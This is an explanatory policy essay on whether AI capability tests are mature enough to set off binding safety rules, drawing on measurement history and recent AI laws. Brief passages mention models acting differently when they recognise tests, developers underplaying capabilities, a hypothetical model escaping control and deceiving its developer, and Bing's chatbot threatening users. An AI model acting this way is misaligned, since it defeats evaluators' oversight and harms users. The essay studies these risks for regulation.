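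The debt check in the last column of the table is the closest thing in these cases to back-testing. A government that spends more than it receives usually has to borrow the difference. If it reports a deficit of €5 billion and its debt rises by €12 billion, it has to explain the other €7 billion. The explanation may be innocent, since borrowing to buy shares adds to debt but not to the deficit. The 2010 regulation lists large and persistent gaps of this kind among the reasons for a special visit. The check is useful because a government that hides spending must also hide the debt, and Greece had under-reported both.

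### When is agreement evidence of accuracy?

Scientists could have ended the dispute over thermometers by declaring one liquid correct, but they could have chosen a bad one. If everyone had adopted water, their results would have been comparable, with everyone reading 26 where a mercury thermometer reads 50. But water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4°C and then expands, so a water thermometer can give the same reading at two different temperatures.

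Some choices are only conventions. No experiment can show that water should freeze at 0 rather than 32, or that a person must have looked for work in the last four weeks to be unemployed. A measurement can still be right or wrong by the chosen standard. Greece's 1999 deficit was above 3% of GDP under the agreed rules, whether or not 3% was a sensible limit.

Agreement between methods is better evidence of accuracy when they could go wrong in different ways, because they are then unlikely to share the same error by accident. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His method implied that silver melts at about 4,700°F. Critics got much lower temperatures from several other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring how much air expanded. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, argues that each of these was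 "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" and that their main strength was their agreement. The critics were much closer to the correct figure, which is about 1,760°F.

For AI, agreement between a biology quiz and a laboratory trial with novices would therefore be much stronger evidence than agreement between two teams using the same quiz. In 2025, the quizzes and the trial gave conflicting results.

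### Proposals for a science of AI evaluation

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites Chang's work on thermometers as a model for refining AI tests, and also draws lessons from car and drug safety. Its main proposal is to compare test results with what happens after release and use the differences to improve the tests. Reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, for example, led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for the young men and boys most at risk. The paper also calls for well-funded public institutions because evaluation has become expensive. In 2022, running one broad set of tests on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone.

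This is a good plan for common harms, such as bad medical advice, because reports arrive quickly, but it can't do much for a weapons trigger.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, look to the social sciences instead, where researchers have long measured disputed ideas such as democracy. They separate four levels, which for a biological weapons threshold might look like this:

| Level | Example |
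|---|---|
| The broad idea | Meaningful help with making a weapon |
| An explicit definition | Doubling the share of novices who finish three set laboratory tasks in eight weeks |
| The measuring instrument | A randomised trial with 150 novices |
| The measurement | The success rates of the two groups |

This framework separates two arguments that people often confuse. Biosecurity experts and the public can debate whether the definition captures what they fear, even if they know nothing about testing AI. Statisticians can then debate whether the trial measures what the definition describes. The unemployment standard has such an explicit definition. Several company thresholds go almost directly from the broad idea to a collection of tests, so when results are ambiguous, it is hard to tell whether people disagree about what should be measured or about how well the tests measure it.

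### What have governments standardised so far?

The main official effort is a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported a preliminary consensus on automated tests after a meeting in December 2025. NIST's AI centre had recently published draft practices for such tests and asked for comments.

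The network completed its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a test, check for questions the model may have seen in training, and compare automatic scoring with human judgement on a sample. It also sensibly says that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may vary the prompts and settings to elicit the best a model can do. They should record each change and its effect. Two careful teams could still get different scores, but these records would help them see why.

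However, the guidance covers only automated tests, chiefly of a model's answers to questions. It leaves out trials that measure how much a model helps people, expert assessments, how to interpret results, and most of the problems specific to testing AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves. Triggers for weapons and hacking depend on all of these. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

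The network has also run joint tests, which are the closest AI counterpart to Regnault's comparisons. In the first, in November 2024, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, multilingual ability and a tendency to make things up. Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the exercise showed even minor differences in method can affect the results. The finding is modest, but testers need to know which differences matter before they can agree on a procedure.

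The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. These exercises aimed to improve testing methods and didn't decide whether any model had crossed a developer's danger threshold.

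NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also sets requirements for developers' evaluations. The tests must support the conclusions drawn from them (internal validity), the results must carry over to real conditions (external validity), and others must be able to reproduce the results. A developer still needs a particular test that meets these requirements.

### What is still missing

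Work on definitions and repeated measurement is under way, though reference standards are mostly absent. Testers can use public benchmarks to compare one model with another, but they don't yet have a fixed point like the boiling point of water, which is used to calibrate thermometers. The regular laboratory trials that Righetti proposes could eventually supply a few rough reference points.

Secrecy limits repeated measurement and published revisions. Canada's AI safety institute, in a post that UK AISI summarises, argues for being as open as possible about methods but withholding dangerous material, such as test questions about weapons. Withholding this material is prudent and also keeps the answers out of future training data. But it means that only a few trusted teams can repeat the tests, whereas anyone with the right equipment could repeat Regnault's experiments. Groups such as METR and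 Epoch AI publish corrections to their own work, but they have no common register of results and revisions like the one Eurostat publishes for deficits.

Government institutes and groups such as METR can measure AI capabilities without profiting from a model's release, but their access is limited. METR had to rely on OpenAI's unverified statements about how it had trained a model, which is close to Eurostat's position before 2010. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. The call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Under their renewed AI security partnership, Britain and Canada have promised to work on compatible security standards, but have committed only to exploring coordinated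 evaluations (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, 2026).

Nobody yet scores capability tests systematically against later outcomes. Governments have proposed sharing reports of serious incidents, which would provide some of the data for this. Seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, went a little further in a declaration announced in Paris on 9 November 2026. They backed independent assessments and better incident reporting, with non-sensitive results going into a public directory. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement included no timetable and no penalties for companies that don't comply.

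## Which differences between AI and these precedents limit the lessons?

It is fairer to compare AI capability tests with early bank rules and fish stock assessments than with today's versions, which make the AI tests look very crude. Regulators began to rely on cod assessments in 1977 and on Basel ratios in 1988, when both were new. The first company AI triggers are also new, at about three years old.

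| | Whaling rule, 1974 | Cod assessments, 1977 | Basel I, 1988 | Red List, 1994 | AI tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Clear (number of whales) | Clear (weight of fish) | Exact for the ratio, rough for risk | Written criteria | Mostly in words, still changing |
| Standard procedure | None for the estimates | None, assessors used judgement | Yes, with national options | Partial, with the map scale left open | First guidance, for automated tests only |
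| Known error | Ignored by the rule | No | No | Ranges, often based on judgement | Some noise measured, bias unknown |
| Checked against outcomes | No | No | No | Only later, and indirectly | Rarely |
| Same answer from others | No | Rarely tried | Mostly, for the ratio | Not reliably | Depends on the set-up |

Error estimates and back-testing are no worse for AI than they were for the precedents. METR publishes confidence intervals and corrections, whereas the Basel Committee never estimated how far its risk weights might be off. The main weakness for AI is the definition of the thresholds, which developers are still rewording.

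This comparison doesn't show that AI triggers will work. Two of the four older indicators, the whale and cod estimates, failed badly in their early years. Whether AI tests can mature as capital ratios did depends on how AI differs from banks, fish and whales.

### Tests that wear out

Basel I lasted about 16 years before Basel II replaced it, while Epoch AI's mathematics test FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted about 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025, and by September 2026 the test was saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. A capital ratio can't saturate in this way because it has no maximum score.

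FrontierMath is an extreme case, but many tests wear out young. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly saturated. Among those less than two years old, the share was 42.9%. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise expected in that gap:

saturation = exp(−(gap ÷ noise)²)

The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how the paper estimates noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, the paper treats a test of 400 questions as though it had only 20, the square root of 400. If the top score is 90% and the fifth is 84%, this gives a saturation of 0.73, which counts as high. Counting all 400 questions would give a saturation below 0.01, which counts as very low. The benchmarks stay in roughly the same order either way.

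One response is to make new tests much harder. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% when a test is launched. It also reports that Ofir Press, who created the software test SWE-bench, suggested writing questions so hard that a model three times as good would still score zero. Harder tests last longer, but a trigger also needs tests that show a model approaching the threshold.

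Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, show why with a simple model. Danger runs from 0 to 10, and the threshold is at 5. If tests have sensitivity r over a stretch of length L, the probability that they detect nothing in that stretch is e^(−rL). Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout. The tests then miss an AI system that has reached 10 with probability e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If evaluators have had time to build good tests only up to level 6, and sensitivity is 0.1 beyond that, the probability becomes:

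e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 41%

Concentrating on very hard tests causes the opposite problem. If sensitivity is 0.1 up to level 6 and high only above it, a system at level 6 has only about a 10% chance of setting off the trigger, even though it has already crossed the threshold. The model makes testing easier than it is in practice, because it has no false alarms and puts all dangers on one scale.

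AI changes quickly, which weakens the lessons that depend on long records, such as the three years of use that Germany required of banks' risk models. Buffers still help, but it becomes more important for a rule to let regulators change the indicator, as the US law on failing banks did. An AI rule could define the danger in its text and let an outside body choose the current tests, each with an expiry date.

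### Few outcomes to learn from

Bank failures and later cod catches exposed errors in earlier estimates, though often too late. AI testers have few or no catastrophic attacks to check their results against, and they can infer little from the absence of attacks. If the chance of an attack were 63% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of three years in a row without one (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so such a run can't rule out even a very high risk.

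Counting exceptions, as banks do, is therefore of little use for weapons triggers. The Red List is a better guide, because researchers tested its criteria on old data about species whose fate they already knew. AI testers could similarly compare older models' release-time test results with what users later got those models to do. This would show how often tests underestimate abilities, though not how often those abilities lead to attacks.

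When no later event is likely to expose an error, agreement between different methods, such as a quiz and a laboratory trial, matters more. The case for rules like the newer whaling procedure, in which uncertainty itself leads to more caution, is also stronger.

### When the thing being measured reacts

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and its developer may also react to being measured. Banks changed their loans and their risk models to suit the capital rules. Cod don't behave differently because scientists are estimating their numbers, although fishing fleets may.

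*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that learn which strategies work and copy successful rivals. The table shows how many firms ended up just inside the legal limit and how much they harmed consumers, measured on the simulation's own scale.

| Rule | Firms just inside the limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Clear and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
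| Clear, with a limit and audit rate that respond to harm and crowding | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| The same, with randomised audits and a check on actual harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Moving the limit barely reduced the crowding. The last design did better without more audits, but most of its reduction in harm came from the check on actual harm, which would rarely have anything to detect for AI weapons triggers. The simulation also uses only invented costs and assumes that firms copy each other more when rules are clear, so it shows that clear rules could encourage gaming but not how much they do.

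Keeping test questions secret may not be a sufficient defence against developers who train for a test. Akhtar's team found that private benchmarks saturated about as much as public ones, though only four of the 60 were private. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six developers competing on 13 benchmarks. When they replaced public tests with secret ones, the gap between a model's score and how well it served users shrank on 10 benchmarks but grew on three. On a medical test, for instance, the secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, in which developers had invested heavily, so scores rose although the models were no better at medicine.

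The researchers chose those scoring weights themselves, and they left out developers' internal danger tests. Incentives also differ on those tests, because a developer wants a high score on a public benchmark but may prefer a low one on a danger test. Keeping the test questions secret does little to stop a developer from trying only half-heartedly to draw out what its model can do.

The lessons from banking about who should do the measuring therefore matter more for AI than the lessons from fish surveys. Outside testers with good access can catch a developer that does too little to elicit a model's capabilities. But a model that behaves differently when tested could recognise their tests too, so they may not catch it, and none of the older cases offers a remedy for that.

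### One stock, many capabilities

The cod assessors disagreed about the size of the stock, but they were all estimating the same quantity, the weight of fish in the sea. An AI model's capability is a mixture of skills, so two models with the same average score can pose very different levels of danger. Suppose a project has five steps that must all succeed, and the outcomes are independent. With one model, a user has a 74% chance of success at every step. With another, the chance is 90% at four steps and 10% at the fifth. Both average 74%, but the user's chance of finishing is 22% with the first model (0.74⁵) and under 7% with the second (0.9⁴ × 0.1).

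Lawmakers have partly avoided this problem by using a quantity that is easier to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that AI thresholds had so far relied mainly on the amount of computing used in training, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It describes a useful threshold as a practical compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what can be measured. Training compute is a single number, like the weight of a fish stock, but it doesn't show which of the five steps a model can help with.

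A buffer is harder to apply to AI than to fish stocks, because AI capability may have no single scale on which to set the margin. Using several criteria, as the Red List does, suits a mixture of skills better, despite the extra false alarms. An explicit definition, which greatly improved unemployment statistics, is even more useful for a word like "capability" that covers many things.

### Could Basel III's buffers work for AI?

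*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, presented in July 2026) proposes AI equivalents for six parts of Basel III and related banking reforms. These equivalents include safety buffers that grow with risk, stricter rules for the most important developers, and shutdown plans modelled on banks' "living wills". The proposal covers AI systems that developers use internally.

The main measure, called effective compute-at-risk, multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Mehta gives this example:

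| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Compute-at-risk | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, and the rule uses the cautious estimate, so this model falls into that tier. The developer in the example had disclosed only part of what the model could access. With fuller disclosure, the range might have been narrower and the tier lower. Uncertainty leads to stricter treatment here, as it does under the newer whaling rule.

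The proposal also includes a Capability Surge Index, which regulators would use to decide when to tighten the rules for the whole industry. The index is based mainly on how fast compute-at-risk is rising across the leading developers, but it also uses results from danger tests and the rate of improvement on benchmarks.

Developers could report their training compute, but there is no agreed scale for autonomy. Measuring autonomy relative to the leader also misses increases shared by all developers. If every developer doubled the autonomy of its systems in one quarter, their relative scores wouldn't change, so the main part of the index wouldn't rise. An older model that stayed the same would appear half as risky. Mehta considers this resetting appropriate for a measure of the whole industry. The danger tests and benchmarks might detect the change, but those are the immature measurements that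 the index was supposed to supplement.

The index is modelled on a banking measure that is itself disputed. Under Basel III, regulators decide when banks should build extra capital partly by looking at the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far the ratio of credit to GDP is above its long-term trend. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because the latest part of a trend is hard to estimate. A first reading of 4 points could be revised to near 0 or near 8. Yet *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* concludes that the gap has been a robust warning sign across many countries and crises. Both findings can be true, because an indicator can be informative on average and still mislead one country in a particular year.

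Regulators could judge the credit gap against a long history of banking crises, but they have no such history for the AI index. The index would also use trends of a few weeks to a few quarters, which are even harder to estimate. AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet, where hidden spending eventually shows up as debt. Mehta acknowledges most of these limits, including that the necessary measurements across developers "do not yet exist", and proposes a voluntary pilot to develop them. A pilot is worthwhile, but regulators could not yet measure the index well enough to tie binding requirements to it.

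### Could simulations test an AI trigger?

The whaling scientists tested their new rule on simulated whales, and an AI trigger could be tested in a similar way. In *Management strategy evaluation*, Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014) say that the simulated stock should fit real data and that the simulated measurement errors should be as large as past ones. The trial must also include how catches affect later surveys, as the whaling trials did. They warn that a badly designed trial can be less useful than a best estimate and improvised advice.

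For AI, a full trial would have to simulate true abilities, imperfect tests, safeguards, and the responses of developers and attackers. Existing simulations cover only parts of this. Bova and colleagues model tests that miss dangers, Dave and colleagues model developers who respond to scores, and He models a regulator that changes its rule. For software tasks, METR's revisions give some idea of how large the simulated test errors should be. For biological weapons, the evidence is little more than one laboratory trial and a few comparisons with quizzes.

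Simulations therefore can't yet show which AI trigger is best or exactly where its threshold should be. But they can already help eliminate rules that won't work, another use that Punt and colleagues list. Suppose a rule required a laboratory trial to confirm every worrying quiz result before safeguards began. If the trial takes a year and a new model comes out every three months, four newer models will have been released by the time the trial ends. A simple simulation would reveal this problem under almost any assumptions about the danger.

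An AI rule that passed simulation tests would still need regular reviews and a clear statement of when regulators may override it, as Punt and colleagues recommend for fisheries. Simulations helped managers choose the catch rule they used for Pacific sardine from 1998 to 2012, but they had to revise it when new data changed the estimated effect of ocean conditions. An AI rule would probably need revising much sooner.

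## Should binding AI triggers wait for better measurement?

If any AI rule written today will soon need revising, governments might reasonably wait until the tests improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025), a scientific review requested by governments, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait and AI suddenly improves, it may be too late to prevent harm. Whether to wait depends mostly on what the rule would require. Duties to test models and publish the results are fairly cheap and produce evidence, so there is little reason to delay them, but a rule that could stop a company for years needs much better measurement.

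### The case for waiting

A bad threshold can last long after people know it is bad. A company can revise its own commitments as it learns, but Karnofsky (2024) points out in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that every change to a law means a new political battle, perhaps with a different balance of power. Creating an agency to write the rules is also hard to reverse. Most US banks entered the financial crisis of 2007 with risk weights based on those of 1988, although regulators had known for years that banks were exploiting them.

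False alarms can also weaken the rule. If several models set off a trigger and then prove harmless, developers will lobby against it, and officials may hesitate to act on a real alarm.

A passed test can do harm too, because a legal requirement makes the result look like official clearance. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither requires a company to have an audit, but one lets an audit help reduce the company's liability for harm. If the audit relied on weak tests, the company could gain legal protection without making its model any safer.

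Arguments like these helped defeat SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his demand for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". It also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. The paper discusses another 2024 article, in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence.

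Immature measurement can also support the opposite conclusion. Karnofsky notes that some people want AI development itself to wait until developers can give strong assurances of safety.

### The case for acting early

Karnofsky thinks both kinds of waiting look less sensible given how long the wait could be. A mature understanding of AI risk "could easily take decades", as it took other industries to understand their own risks. Some questions, such as how much a future model could help someone make a weapon, may have no solid answer until a model exists that clearly poses the danger. He therefore recommends that companies develop safety practices the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. Using imperfect practices may be the fastest way to collect the data needed to develop better ones.

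The older cases support this only in part. The EU's deficit limit led to better checks on the figures, though only after years of Greek misreporting. The failures of the 1974 whaling rule led to a much better rule. But scientists corrected their northern cod estimates only after about a decade of overfishing. A crude indicator improves with use only if someone compares it with other evidence and can change the rule in time.

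Legislation is also slow compared with AI progress. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, warns that lawmakers may be too late if they wait until a model crosses a dangerous threshold and then need another 24 months to pass a law. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, METR's estimate in January 2026, they would grow nearly 50-fold in 24 months.

Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is biased, so a policy that relies only on it will neglect some risks. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Evidence about rare disasters is also misleading, because a dangerous system can have a good record until it fails. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Even if every launch had a 10%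 chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

They also compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, and Casper and colleagues point out that five members of Bommasani's group had industry ties that their article didn't originally disclose. But tobacco companies were disputing a danger already supported by a lot of evidence, whereas independent researchers honestly disagree about how dangerous AI models are.

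Their most useful argument relies on the difference between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation covers how developers work and what they must document. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, external risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

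A trigger regime combines a process rule, the duty to test models for a dangerous ability, with a substantive rule, the duty to withhold any model that has it. Lawmakers can adopt the first without the second. Many of the researchers who wanted a high standard of evidence in 2024 have since called for governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers, so the two sides now disagree less than one would think from their slogans.

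Companies may object that disclosure will eventually lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. They also argue that, without a duty to keep records, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because lawyers can use the documents against them in court. But Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the risk that process rules create false confidence, since a required test that misses a danger can reassure people more than no test would.

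### When is it worth acting on weak evidence?

A simple example shows how the decision depends on costs. Suppose that a missed crossing costs 20 times as much as a false alarm and that the safeguards would prevent all of the harm. If p is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and a false alarm costs 1, adding the safeguards is better when:

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p), so p > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

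The developer should therefore add safeguards even when the model is probably harmless. This reasoning supports the practice of acting when a danger can't be ruled out, provided the safeguards impose little burden.

It also shows when a crude test is good enough. In the earlier quiz example, a fail cut the chance that a model was dangerous from 20% to about 1%, so the safeguards could stay off. But once 95% of harmless models pass the quiz, a fail still leaves a 9% chance. The safeguards should then be on whether a model passes or fails, so the quiz no longer helps with the decision.

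The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Add safeguards if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| The safeguards prevent only half of the harm | 9.1% |
| Acting produces data worth half a false alarm | 2.4% |
| Each false alarm also makes the rule less likely to survive | 16.7% |
| The response costs ten times as much | 33.3% |

In the third row, the developer gains the data whether or not the model is dangerous, so the condition becomes 20p + 0.5 > 1 − p. In the fourth row, suppose the rule's value over its remaining life is 30 times the cost of a false alarm, and each false alarm raises the chance of repeal by 10 percentage points. This adds 3 to the cost of a false alarm, so the condition becomes 20p > 4(1 − p).

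Nobody has measured either effect for AI. Better data is also a weaker argument for a binding trigger than it seems, because required tests alone could supply most of it, and running the safeguards mainly shows how well they work. Damage to credibility is a reason for patience, but a missed crossing could discredit a rule even more than a false alarm would.

The last row explains much of the disagreement about AI triggers. The same evidence can justify a classifier but not a long pause, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision to keep some safeguards when it dropped its commitment to stop. The 20-to-1 ratio is only an assumption. If a missed crossing could lead to a mass-casualty attack, the ratio might be 1,000 to 1, and the developer should act on a probability of 0.1%. No current biology test could show that the probability for a capable model was below that.

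### How much measurement does each design need?

Lawmakers can choose something between a strict trigger and no rule. Non-binding goals need the least measurement, because nothing happens automatically when a company misses one. They let people try out an indicator, but they may not change behaviour when it matters. Canada's ministers, for example, set cod quotas at nearly twice the target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary AI commitments unevenly.

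A training-compute threshold needs only a count of operations. By a common rule of thumb, the count is roughly 6 × the number of weights in the model × the number of training tokens. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations. A developer can plan the number of weights and tokens before training starts.

Casper and colleagues agree that compute can be a poor proxy for danger, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well themselves. If the threshold only decides who must register or report, a false alarm causes some unnecessary paperwork. They would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before a rule used compute to restrict a model's release.

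A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), developers have recently made large gains by improving models after the main training run and by using more compute when the model answers. California's law counts compute for fine-tuning and other later training, but not compute for answering. Greater efficiency causes a similar problem. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2026 would take only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, well below the threshold.

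If the law requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so the government doesn't need to decide which test is right. Transformer favours this approach because too little is known about which capabilities to test for, and because competitive pressure may lead companies to ignore voluntary promises. Karnofsky similarly suggests that early laws could require features such as outside audits but leave the details to companies, that new government institutes could start with limited powers, and that courts could receive general guidance on lawsuits about AI harms. However, a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one, so the law may punish a company for making a clear promise.

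A rule that makes the developer prove its model is below the threshold needs the most measurement, and the laboratory trial with novices shows how hard that proof could be. Suppose a developer had to show, with a standard 95% interval, that fewer than 10% of novices could finish the work with its model. The interval for the group with AI reached about 13%, so the developer would have failed. A group twice the size with the same success rate would have lowered the top of the interval to just under 10%, but the trial was already slow and expensive.

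Such a burden gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, as the newer whaling rule does for surveys. But if no affordable test can meet the standard, the AI rule in effect requires the safeguards for every advanced model.

The EU AI Act places a milder burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but lets the developer argue that its model is an exception. The government can apply the presumption without a capability test, and a developer that wants an exemption has to supply the evidence.

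Any of these designs can include scheduled review. It reduces the danger of an outdated threshold, but how much depends on whether the reviewer can change the rule or only recommend a change.

### What the laws chose

None of the four main laws ties a fixed safeguard to a particular capability-test result. They use compute to decide which developers they cover, and leave much of the choice of tests to the developers.

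| Law | Compute threshold | How it treats dangerous capabilities | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Developers assess and reduce risks, with guidance from a code of practice | In force since 2024, code published in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Large developers set and publish thresholds, and must follow their own frameworks | Enacted in September 2025 |
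| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Same basic approach as California | Amended, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Same basic approach, plus a yearly outside audit | Signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027, audits start in 2028 |

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies the framework duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as expert-level help with a weapon. The state defines the harm, and each developer decides which test results would indicate it. This avoids writing a test score into law, but two companies can set very different thresholds for the same danger.

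A company can also weaken its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. A change like Anthropic's in February 2026 would be allowed as long as the company explained it. Under the law, though, a company can't quietly ignore its framework while it is in force.

Illinois adds a yearly audit by outsiders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's law as closely following the definitions and thresholds in California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audit as the main difference, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a wider move from disclosure to verification.

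The May 2026 version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the auditor see unredacted documents and bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. These protections are stronger than those METR had when it needed OpenAI's approval to publish. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company that faithfully ran a poor test could still pass.

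The laws should also produce some of the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, because companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the government gains ways to check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

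The incident reports may be of limited use because California and the May version of the Illinois bill both define a critical incident narrowly. California requires a report within 15 days, and the Illinois bill within 72 hours. If a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's systems, the incident generally counts only if someone is hurt, the damage is catastrophic, or the model deceived its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. Many near misses would go unreported, although people could learn from them which tests had failed, without waiting for a disaster. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

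Both states have scheduled reviews. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. The May version of the Illinois bill requires the state's emergency agency to recommend any updates each year from 2029. The legislature in each state would still have to act on the recommendations. California's review also covers only who must comply, not which capabilities should set off safeguards.

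So far these laws have not become frozen, as opponents of early regulation feared they would. Within about a year of SB 53, California had passed its laws on auditors, and Newsom had ordered officials to speed them up and convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the state published proposals for safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. The federal government was moving the other way. In late September, AI executives met President Trump to endorse a plan that favoured self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

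California's experience doesn't yet show that early rules are easy to correct, because the state has mostly added to its AI laws. Removing a requirement that proves useless may be harder, especially once auditors and companies have built their work around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to describe in detail how the new laws affect safety practices or the risks themselves.
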